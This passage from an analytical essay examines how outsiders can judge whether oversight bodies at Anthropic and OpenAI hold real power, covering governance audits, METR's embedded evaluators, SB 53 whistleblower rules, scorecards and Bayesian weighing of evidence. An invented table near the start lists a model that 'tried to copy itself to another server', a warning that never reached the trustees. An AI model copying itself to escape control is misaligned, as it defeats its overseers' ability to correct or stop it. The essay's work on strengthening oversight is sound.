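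For Anthropic, the auditor would start with the Trust Agreement, the charter and any side agreements. Small provisions in these documents can matter a great deal. loops found that before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied board vote. One of the Trust's seats was empty at the time, so if the remaining six directors had split evenly, he would have decided. The auditor would check whether that rule survived the listing.

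Next, the auditor would compare the minutes and Risk Reports with the records of staff concerns. The auditor could pick a release, find every serious warning about it and check whether each one reached the trustees. The entries below are invented.

| Warning about a model released on 20 March | Staff first wrote it down | Trustees received it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives useful help with a dangerous virus | 3 March | 10 March |
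| Half the misuse tests are incomplete | 12 March | 24 March |
| It tried to copy itself to another server | 15 March | Never |

The trustees could have acted only on the warning about the virus. If management had shown an outsider just that entry, the process would have looked excellent. The auditor therefore has to choose which release to examine and search the engineers' own records, not just the papers management sent to the trustees. Even a complete paper trail would show only that the trustees had a chance to object, not that an objection would have changed anything.

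If a company refuses to publish its legal terms, an auditor could read them and publish an opinion, as Stein-Perlman suggested. Answers to fixed questions, such as whose votes count towards an override, would be more useful than a general impression and would reveal no trade secrets.

Who chooses the auditor also matters. Suppose outsiders see a 30% chance that an agreement is strong enough to provide real oversight, and that 90% of competent lawyers would approve of a strong agreement and 20% would approve of a weak one. If outsiders pick one lawyer and she approves, their estimate should rise to about 66%. But if the company can consult five lawyers privately and publish the opinion it likes best, a weak agreement has a 67% chance of winning at least one approval, so a published approval should raise the estimate only to about 39%. Letting a known critic name the auditor would remove most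 of this problem.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

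Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had since become more open.

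Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. A favourable report from an evaluator at the lowest level therefore deserves much less weight than one from METR, even if both are equally honest.

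The exclusion of privileged material could become a loophole. American law generally protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. If staff routinely sent their worst safety findings to Anthropic's lawyers and asked for advice, management might claim that METR couldn't read those messages. The underlying facts are not privileged, so METR should ask for the test results themselves and report how often Anthropic withholds documents as privileged.

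Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard. It has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It is harder to tell whether Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, meets the standard, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. The partnership gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if its evaluators are scrupulous.

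Anthropic also chose METR, and outsiders need to know whether Anthropic can end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed some safeguards, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits of its access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That is promising, but employees will speak more freely if managers can't find out who talked.

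Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. His company sells security services, but the staffing ratio supports his objection. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300, or nearly 900 employees for each evaluator. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

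The larger difference is that a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its findings, but it can't stop a release. Anthropic's trustees could partly make up for this, since they can already request outside reviews of Risk Reports. If METR's reports went to the trustees and management at the same time, and the board had to reply within 60 days, a warning would be much harder for management to ignore.

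Granting this access is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to expose the company to criticism, although they announced it eleven days before filing for the listing, when a reputation for safety was unusually valuable. The access isn't yet evidence that the Trust has power. METR's right to publish on Anthropic's practices may be broad enough to cover the Trust. If METR asked what the trustees had received before each major release and what happened when they objected, it could produce the first independent account of how the Trust works.

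### OpenAI's more limited first phase

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But he concludes that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised on 12 September, because they don't give the assessors the access an employee would have. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

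Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to something stronger. It could, since an assessor may reasonably start with a narrow project. But OpenAI measured itself against the easier of its two promises. An outsider should check whether a second phase brings broader access, and whether the assessors are allowed to ask about the Safety and Security Committee as well as the models.

### Information, staff and money for the oversight bodies

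Outside inspectors matter less if the oversight body can investigate for itself. Anthropic's trustees receive regular briefings, but management chooses what to include. Directors, by contrast, have a right under Delaware law to examine the company's books and records for purposes related to their role. A trustee who suspects a briefing is incomplete may therefore do better to ask a director to check the records.

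Narasimhan and Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, would be the natural people to ask. KSL reports that neither works at Anthropic, so neither has a boss there who could pressure them. The company could make the committee more useful by requiring it to tell the trustees whenever it disagrees with management.

Anthropic explains on the cover of its prospectus how the trustees elect directors, but not what money or staff the trustees have. The Trust has some kind of team, since Fontaine mentioned meeting it before he became a trustee. It matters who hires the team's members and who can dismiss them, because if they are Anthropic employees on loan, they may not want to write a memo that their next manager will dislike.

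A proper staff for the trustees would cost very little. About $10 million would pay a small group of lawyers and engineers for a year, and Anthropic takes in that much every 80 minutes or so at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Any frontier company could easily afford this, so granting the money doesn't show that a company is willing to make sacrifices. But well-informed trustees are more dangerous to a management that hopes to overrule them than to one that means to listen. A budget that the trustees control and management cannot cut would therefore be better evidence of real governance than its size suggests.

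When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it said it would retain outside experts to support the work, including Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official. But the company, not the committee, was to retain them. The committee can make good use of its power to halt a release only if it can judge the tests, so it should be able to choose advisers that management hasn't worked with and ask the engineers its own questions.

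### Can a warning get past management?

An inspector or trustee often doesn't know what to ask until an employee speaks up. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. OpenAI then said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from their promises.

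Until then, outsiders could have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had little to complain about. The agreements made that silence nearly worthless as evidence, but outsiders did not know to discount it because the agreements were secret. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to drop such terms and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

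California has since made part of this law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

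These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. Any other engineer who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegal conduct, and a contractor may have no protection. An employee who loses their job can sue, but the case may take years, and other companies may hesitate to hire them in the meantime.

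SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the complaints with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a complaint accuses. This stops management from keeping complaints to itself. But Anthropic's trustees are neither officers nor directors, so the law doesn't entitle them to see the complaints. And because the law requires sharing only once a quarter, a company could release a model before its directors learned that an employee had objected.

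Anthropic's rules have had a similar gap. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a way to take reports about that officer to a director. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns. These protections were useful, but a complaint about the chief executive's judgement would still have gone first to someone who worked for him.

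OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the safety advisers' recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. This is a good idea because a researcher who knows what the advisers recommended can tell when management has ignored them. It would be better still if that researcher could write directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

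An oversight body could open its own channel for complaints from employees. An outside law firm could receive the complaints, remove identifying details and pass them to the trustees within two days, without telling management. Some complaints would come from grudges or misunderstandings, so the trustees would need staff to sort them. A company would lose almost nothing by allowing the channel unless its managers hide bad news, in which case they would lose control over what the trustees know. Allowing it would therefore be better evidence of real oversight than most of the appointments in the Trust's history.

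Because Anthropic is a listed company, federal law also protects its employees if they report suspected securities fraud. An employee who believes that the prospectus misdescribed the trustees' power can report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In large cases, the commission pays people whose information led to the case between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Brundage proposed similar rewards for exposing false claims about AI safety anywhere in the world. He hoped that the rewards would deter false claims, so that few people would ever collect them, but warned that a careless design could tempt people to leak dangerous technology or invent wrongdoing.

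### Duties that reveal little about intent

A company that sets up an anonymous complaints channel because SB 53 requires one reveals little about its intentions. Suppose 98% of companies with real oversight would comply, and 95% of those with nominal oversight. Compliance then barely changes the odds that a company's oversight is real. A breach would be more informative, since companies with nominal oversight would break the law 2.5 times as often. Doing more than the law requires, such as sending complaints to the trustees as well as the directors, is informative because the company could have refused.

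The duties are still useful because they produce records. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and their use of outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must say how far outside evaluators took part. The law fines them up to $1 million for a breach, which is small for companies of this size, but a false statement would also harm their reputation. Legislators dropped a proposal to require yearly outside audits from 2030 before passing the law, so a company that pays for such an audit still does so voluntarily.

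A company's actions before a law passes can reveal more than its compliance afterwards. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when it could have stayed silent. The endorsement is only moderate evidence for its claim to want binding rules, because Anthropic already did much of what the law would require and its less careful rivals had more to change.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Because all six companies signed, a signature doesn't distinguish a company with real oversight from one without it. Anthropic says it pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", which could describe either METR's six resident staff or a short review by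 a consultant. A board committee is also weak evidence of oversight if management can choose its members and disregard its advice.

Some proposals would reward companies for accepting inspection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and members would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse their models. This protection would make joining more attractive to every company, including those with nominal oversight, so under Spence's condition membership would be weak evidence of a company's intentions. The scheme might still make the industry safer if the certifiers were strict.

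Inspectors need oversight too, as the factories in Gujarat showed. Ball would let several certifiers compete, which could encourage better methods but could also send developers to the most lenient one. His safeguards against this include government oversight of the certifiers. The sponsors of California's AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct.

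### Secrets, spies and candid meetings

Every outsider with access to a frontier company's systems is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. A stolen model could do more harm than a badly run trust, so Anthropic had good reason to withhold model architecture from METR. A governance auditor would need much less access. For example, an auditor tracing when a warning reached the trustees can work in a locked room on a company computer, without seeing the model's weights or the method for making a dangerous virus.

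Commercial secrets are harder to separate from safety information. One person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks. For example, knowing how much computing power was used in training can help an evaluator judge how capable a model will be, but it can also help a rival copy the model. Brundage is somewhat encouraged by inspections of chemical factories, which check for weapons while protecting the owners' intellectual property. He suggests that auditors could confirm certain claims without revealing all the evidence behind them. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters most when the evidence stays secret.

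The harm to deliberation is easier to overlook. Trustees who expect an auditor to read their minutes may avoid awkward questions or settle matters by telephone. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of its meetings would become public after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the discussions before and after the change. Less experienced members prepared more thoroughly and referred to more data, but they also became less willing to debate. The researchers thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm.

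Trustees deciding whether to confront a chief executive may need more privacy than central bankers do. An auditor could read their minutes a year later and publish only a few facts, such as when each warning arrived, whether the trustees objected and whether the release went ahead anyway. The trustees could then argue freely, and management would know that someone would eventually compare the dates of the warnings with the date of the release.

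## How an outsider can weigh the record

No auditor has published such a comparison for Anthropic or OpenAI, so outsiders have to work from filings, announcements and press reports. They will judge this evidence more fairly if they ask the same questions about every event. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies this method to six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary promises. Rost asked six questions about each case, rated the answers on a four-point scale from strong to failing, and presented the ratings as one analyst's judgements. Rost chose the cases before rating them, and outsiders should choose their events in advance too, because someone who already distrusts a company will otherwise remember mostly its failures.

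### Seven questions about one event

1. What did somebody decide? "Anthropic cares about safety" is too vague to test, but "Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026" is a decision with a date.
2. Which document proves it? The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard of AI companies, reports that xAI gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 but still claimed that status in court a year later. Anyone who relied on the court papers instead of the charter would have been misled.
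3. Who made the decision? "The board approved it" is not a full answer. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, but Financial Express reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.
4. What did management want beforehand? Old plans, launch dates and lobbying are better evidence than what managers say afterwards.
5. Who could have reversed the decision, and did they have time to try? The answer can change quickly. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares around the listing, and that the further funding Anthropic could request from Google then fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google therefore has less to withhold than it had a month earlier.
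6. What did the decision cost, and who paid?
7. How likely was the same event if oversight was nominal? It helps to write down a rough percentage for real oversight and another for nominal oversight before reading anyone else's opinion.

Anthropic's decision in October 2026 to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund shows how the questions work together. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund*. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) adds that the plan needed stockholders' approval, so the terms they voted on would be the best evidence of what Anthropic promised. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the shares stay within the group until the fund gives them away, and the board might be able to change the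 fund's purpose later unless the terms prevent this. Management clearly wanted the fund, and a company with a purely nominal trust could have set up the same one just as easily. The fund is therefore weak evidence of the Trust's power and moderate evidence of the leaders' good intentions.

Outsiders differ in what they can easily find out. A journalist can write to the company and publish its reply or report its refusal. An investor can ask to see board minutes, since Delaware law lets stockholders inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as looking into suspected misconduct. Employees may know what management wanted before the announcement, though they should find out which disclosures the law protects before passing anything on. A regulator with the power to demand documents can use them to establish facts that other outsiders have to guess.

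### Eight events, rated

The table below rates eight events as evidence of the oversight body's power and, separately, of the good intentions of the company's leaders. Evidence is weak if its likelihood ratio is below 2, moderate if between 2 and 5, and strong if above 5. For an outsider who starts at 30%, a ratio of 2 would raise the estimate to 46% and a ratio of 5 to 68%. Equally strong evidence against would lower the estimate from 30% to 18% or 8%.

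In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to free its for-profit company from the nonprofit's control. Critics objected, and some asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025, the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Event | Power of the oversight body | Leaders' good intentions | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
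| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February 2026 | Weak, against | Moderate, against | The trustees could only advise, and the promise was about to become expensive |
| Anthropic refuses the Defense Department's terms, February 2026 | Weak, for | Strong, for | The leaders risked a large loss, but nothing shows that the trustees had a part in it |
| Anthropic announces a Trust-appointed board majority, April 2026 | Weak, for | Weak, for | It came late, and Anthropic did not make clear who the fourth director was |
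| Anthropic hires one of its trustees, August 2026 | Moderate, against | Weak, against | Other trustees may now hope for a job there |
| Anthropic lets METR's evaluators work inside the company, October 2026 | Weak, for | Moderate, for | METR can publish criticism but cannot stop a release |
| OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman, November 2023 | Strong, against | Weak, against | Staff and Microsoft forced the board to give way within days, and the accusations against Altman remain disputed |
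| OpenAI drops its plan to end the nonprofit's control, May 2025 | Moderate, for | Moderate, against | The leaders wanted the change and did not get it, but outside pressure did much of the work |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Weak, for | Moderate, for | The delay was costly, but nobody has shown that the safety committee asked for it |

These ratings are judgements, and two of them could easily be different. The dropped restructuring plan would be only weak evidence of the nonprofit's power if the attorneys general would have blocked it regardless of what the nonprofit's directors thought. Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms might be only moderate evidence of good intentions, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company's other military work. In June 2026, when interviewers asked Dario Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed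 around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that this use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

None of the eight events is strong evidence that an oversight body has power. The strongest evidence that one lacks power is also the oldest, and it concerns an OpenAI board whose members have nearly all left. OpenAI has since accepted conditions that two states can enforce. An outsider assessing OpenAI today should therefore give that evidence less weight than its rating suggests.

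### What scorecards measure

Published scorecards can save outsiders some work, but they mostly measure what companies disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording. They answered the questions for 16 companies using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, and counted a missing document as a no. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, while OpenAI scored 83.3% and Anthropic 80%.

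Some companies earned points without having to do anything. Wang and colleagues gave companies that made no audio or image models full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average for that promise to 92.2%. A reader can also check the paper's averages against the individual scores. The abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, while the results section gives 22.9%. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%, and the abstract's figure is probably right.

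Only one of the 30 questions comes close to covering who has power inside a company. To pass it, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI and Anthropic failed despite having the highest totals, while Inflection scored 36.7% overall. A high total therefore doesn't show that anyone at the company can overrule management. Failing this question doesn't show that no one can, since a company may have a powerful team and publish nothing about it.

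The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, followed by OpenAI. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

Those governance grades rest on four indicators, three about whistleblowing and one about the company's legal structure. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's B depends on the Trust. The experts also saw an outdated description of the Trust. The institute reused its text from summer 2025, which referred to five trustees, although only three were serving in early June 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists only four after Bernanke's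 arrival in July. The text also said the Trust would gain a board majority within four years, and omitted Anthropic's April announcement that the Trust already had one.

The institute's review of companies' safety frameworks dealt more directly with who holds power. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It also urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, the employees who advise on safeguards. Scorecards can reveal gaps like these and show that a policy has weakened since the last edition, but they cannot show that a power could still be used in a dispute. The institute acknowledges that it can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the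 nine companies completed the institute's survey.

A scorecard's intended audience also matters. PitchBook (2026), which sells financial data to investors, gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" before the company published its prospectus. It expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders gained control through special shares and whether the Trust kept its status. PitchBook also considered Anthropic's structure simpler than OpenAI's. Simplicity helps investors value shares, but it doesn't show that oversight is real, because removing an oversight body would also make a company's structure simpler.

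### Mistakes in adding up the evidence

Scorecards make it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an auditor publishes a favourable report on a company's governance, and a scorecard then gives the company a high grade based on that report. In this invented example, 300 companies have real oversight and 700 have nominal oversight. Favourable reports go to 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 180 and 140 companies, and the same percentages get high grades. The report therefore raises an outsider's estimate that the company's oversight is real from 30% to 56%. Someone who treats the grade as separate evidence will apply the likelihood ratio of 3 twice and arrive at 79%.

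But the people who gave the grade had read the auditor's report. Suppose that among companies with a favourable report, 90% of those with real oversight and 80% of those with nominal oversight also get a high grade. Then 162 companies with real oversight and 112 with nominal oversight have both a favourable report and a high grade. The probability that a company with both has real oversight is therefore 59%, so the grade should have added 3 percentage points, not 23.

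Press coverage causes the same problem. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* relies on a CNBC report, which relies on Anthropic's prospectus. Lichtenberg, NDTV Profit and Financial Express all describe the same filing, so an outsider who has read all five accounts still has only one piece of evidence. A company's own figures can also overlap. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, but that figure already includes the 5% fund and founders' and employees' pledges.

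Another mistake is to treat silence as a sign of weak oversight. The Future of Life Institute's experts disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where nobody had publicly reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Some gave weight to the lack of incidents, while others saw little to evaluate. Trustees who have never had a public dispute are hard to judge for the same reason. A refusal to answer is more informative than silence. Suppose 70% of companies with real oversight would tell a journalist whose votes count towards an override, compared with 40% of those with nominal oversight. A refusal should then lower the estimated probability that a company's oversight is real from 30% to about 18%. If nobody has asked, the lack of an answer should hardly change the estimate.

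Outsiders can also give a company too much credit for disclosures it selected. If trustees object to ten plans and management gives way on two minor ones, the company can publish those two and appear to obey its trustees every time. An outsider should ask how many objections the trustees made in total, because if the company won't say, the two published cases are very weak evidence that management listens to them.

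Finally, a company can aim for a high score on a checklist instead of what the checklist is meant to measure. The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 items in five groups, and Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10. It scored zero on two items that call for confirming reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Promising both in its policy, and getting full marks for them, would raise its average to about 6.5. Anthropic also scored zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Adding one would raise the average by only about 0.25, because that item belongs to a larger group. Yet the channel would do much more than the two promises to stop executives from burying complaints about themselves, so a company that wanted better oversight would add it first.

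### Which measures would be worth most

The next table ranks ten measures by how much they would help an outsider judge an oversight body's power. Measures rank higher if they are hard for a company with nominal oversight to imitate and easy for outsiders to check, and lower if they might do harm. Cost affects the ranking less, as Spence's condition implies. The ranking is a judgement, like the ratings above.

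| Rank | Measure | Cost to the company | Difficulty of imitation | Ease of verification | Risk of harm | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A six-month wait before an override takes effect | Low | High | High, if the text is public | Low | Trustees and stockholders |
| 2 | No release without the body's written consent | Moderate | High | High | Moderate: needless delays | Anthropic's board, and its stockholders if the rule goes into the charter; at OpenAI, the Foundation through the directors it appoints |
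| 3 | An audit of the governance, with freedom to publish | Low | High | High | Low: some loss of candour | The company |
| 4 | A Foundation majority that does not sit on OpenAI's board | Low | Moderate | High | Low: less knowledge of the business | The Foundation |
| 5 | An outside party with the right to sue | Moderate | High | High | Moderate: unjustified lawsuits | Founders and stockholders, or lawmakers |
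| 6 | A complaints channel from staff to the body | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | The body and the company |
| 7 | A known critic as a member | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate: poor judgement | The Trust or the Foundation |
| 8 | A published log of objections and results | Low | Moderate | Low without an auditor | Moderate: less frank discussion | The Trust or the Foundation |
| 9 | A deposit the company forfeits if it ignores the body | Moderate | High only if the deposit is very large | High | Moderate: management may treat it as a price | The company's board |
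| 10 | Another large gift to charity | High | Low | High | Low | Founders or the company's board |

The waiting period ranks above the consent rule because it carries less risk and would protect the trustees' other powers, including a consent rule if they had one.

The OpenAI Foundation could take several of these steps without asking founders or investors. It appoints all the company's directors, so it could choose people who favour a consent rule and a governance audit. It could also recruit enough new members to its own board to end the overlap with the company's board. Because it faces so few obstacles, its failure to act is more informative than the same failure by Anthropic's trustees would be. The most likely explanation is that the people who would have to vote for these changes sit on both boards and are content with the present arrangement.

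Anthropic's trustees can do less alone. They could appoint a critic after consulting the company, and publish a log as far as their confidentiality duties allow. They could also ask board candidates whether they favour a consent rule, but they couldn't make a candidate promise to vote for one, because directors must use their own judgement once in office.

The waiting period would require a change to the Trust Agreement. Under the rules that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trustees and directors could amend the agreement without stockholders' consent only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Since then, the trustees have needed that consent even for a change that every director supports. If those rules still apply, the founders may have enough votes to decide whether the trustees get this protection.

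Regulators can ask for the most when a company needs something from them. If OpenAI asks the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 conditions before a stock market listing, as Fried thinks it might, they could refuse unless most of the Foundation's directors stay off the company's board.
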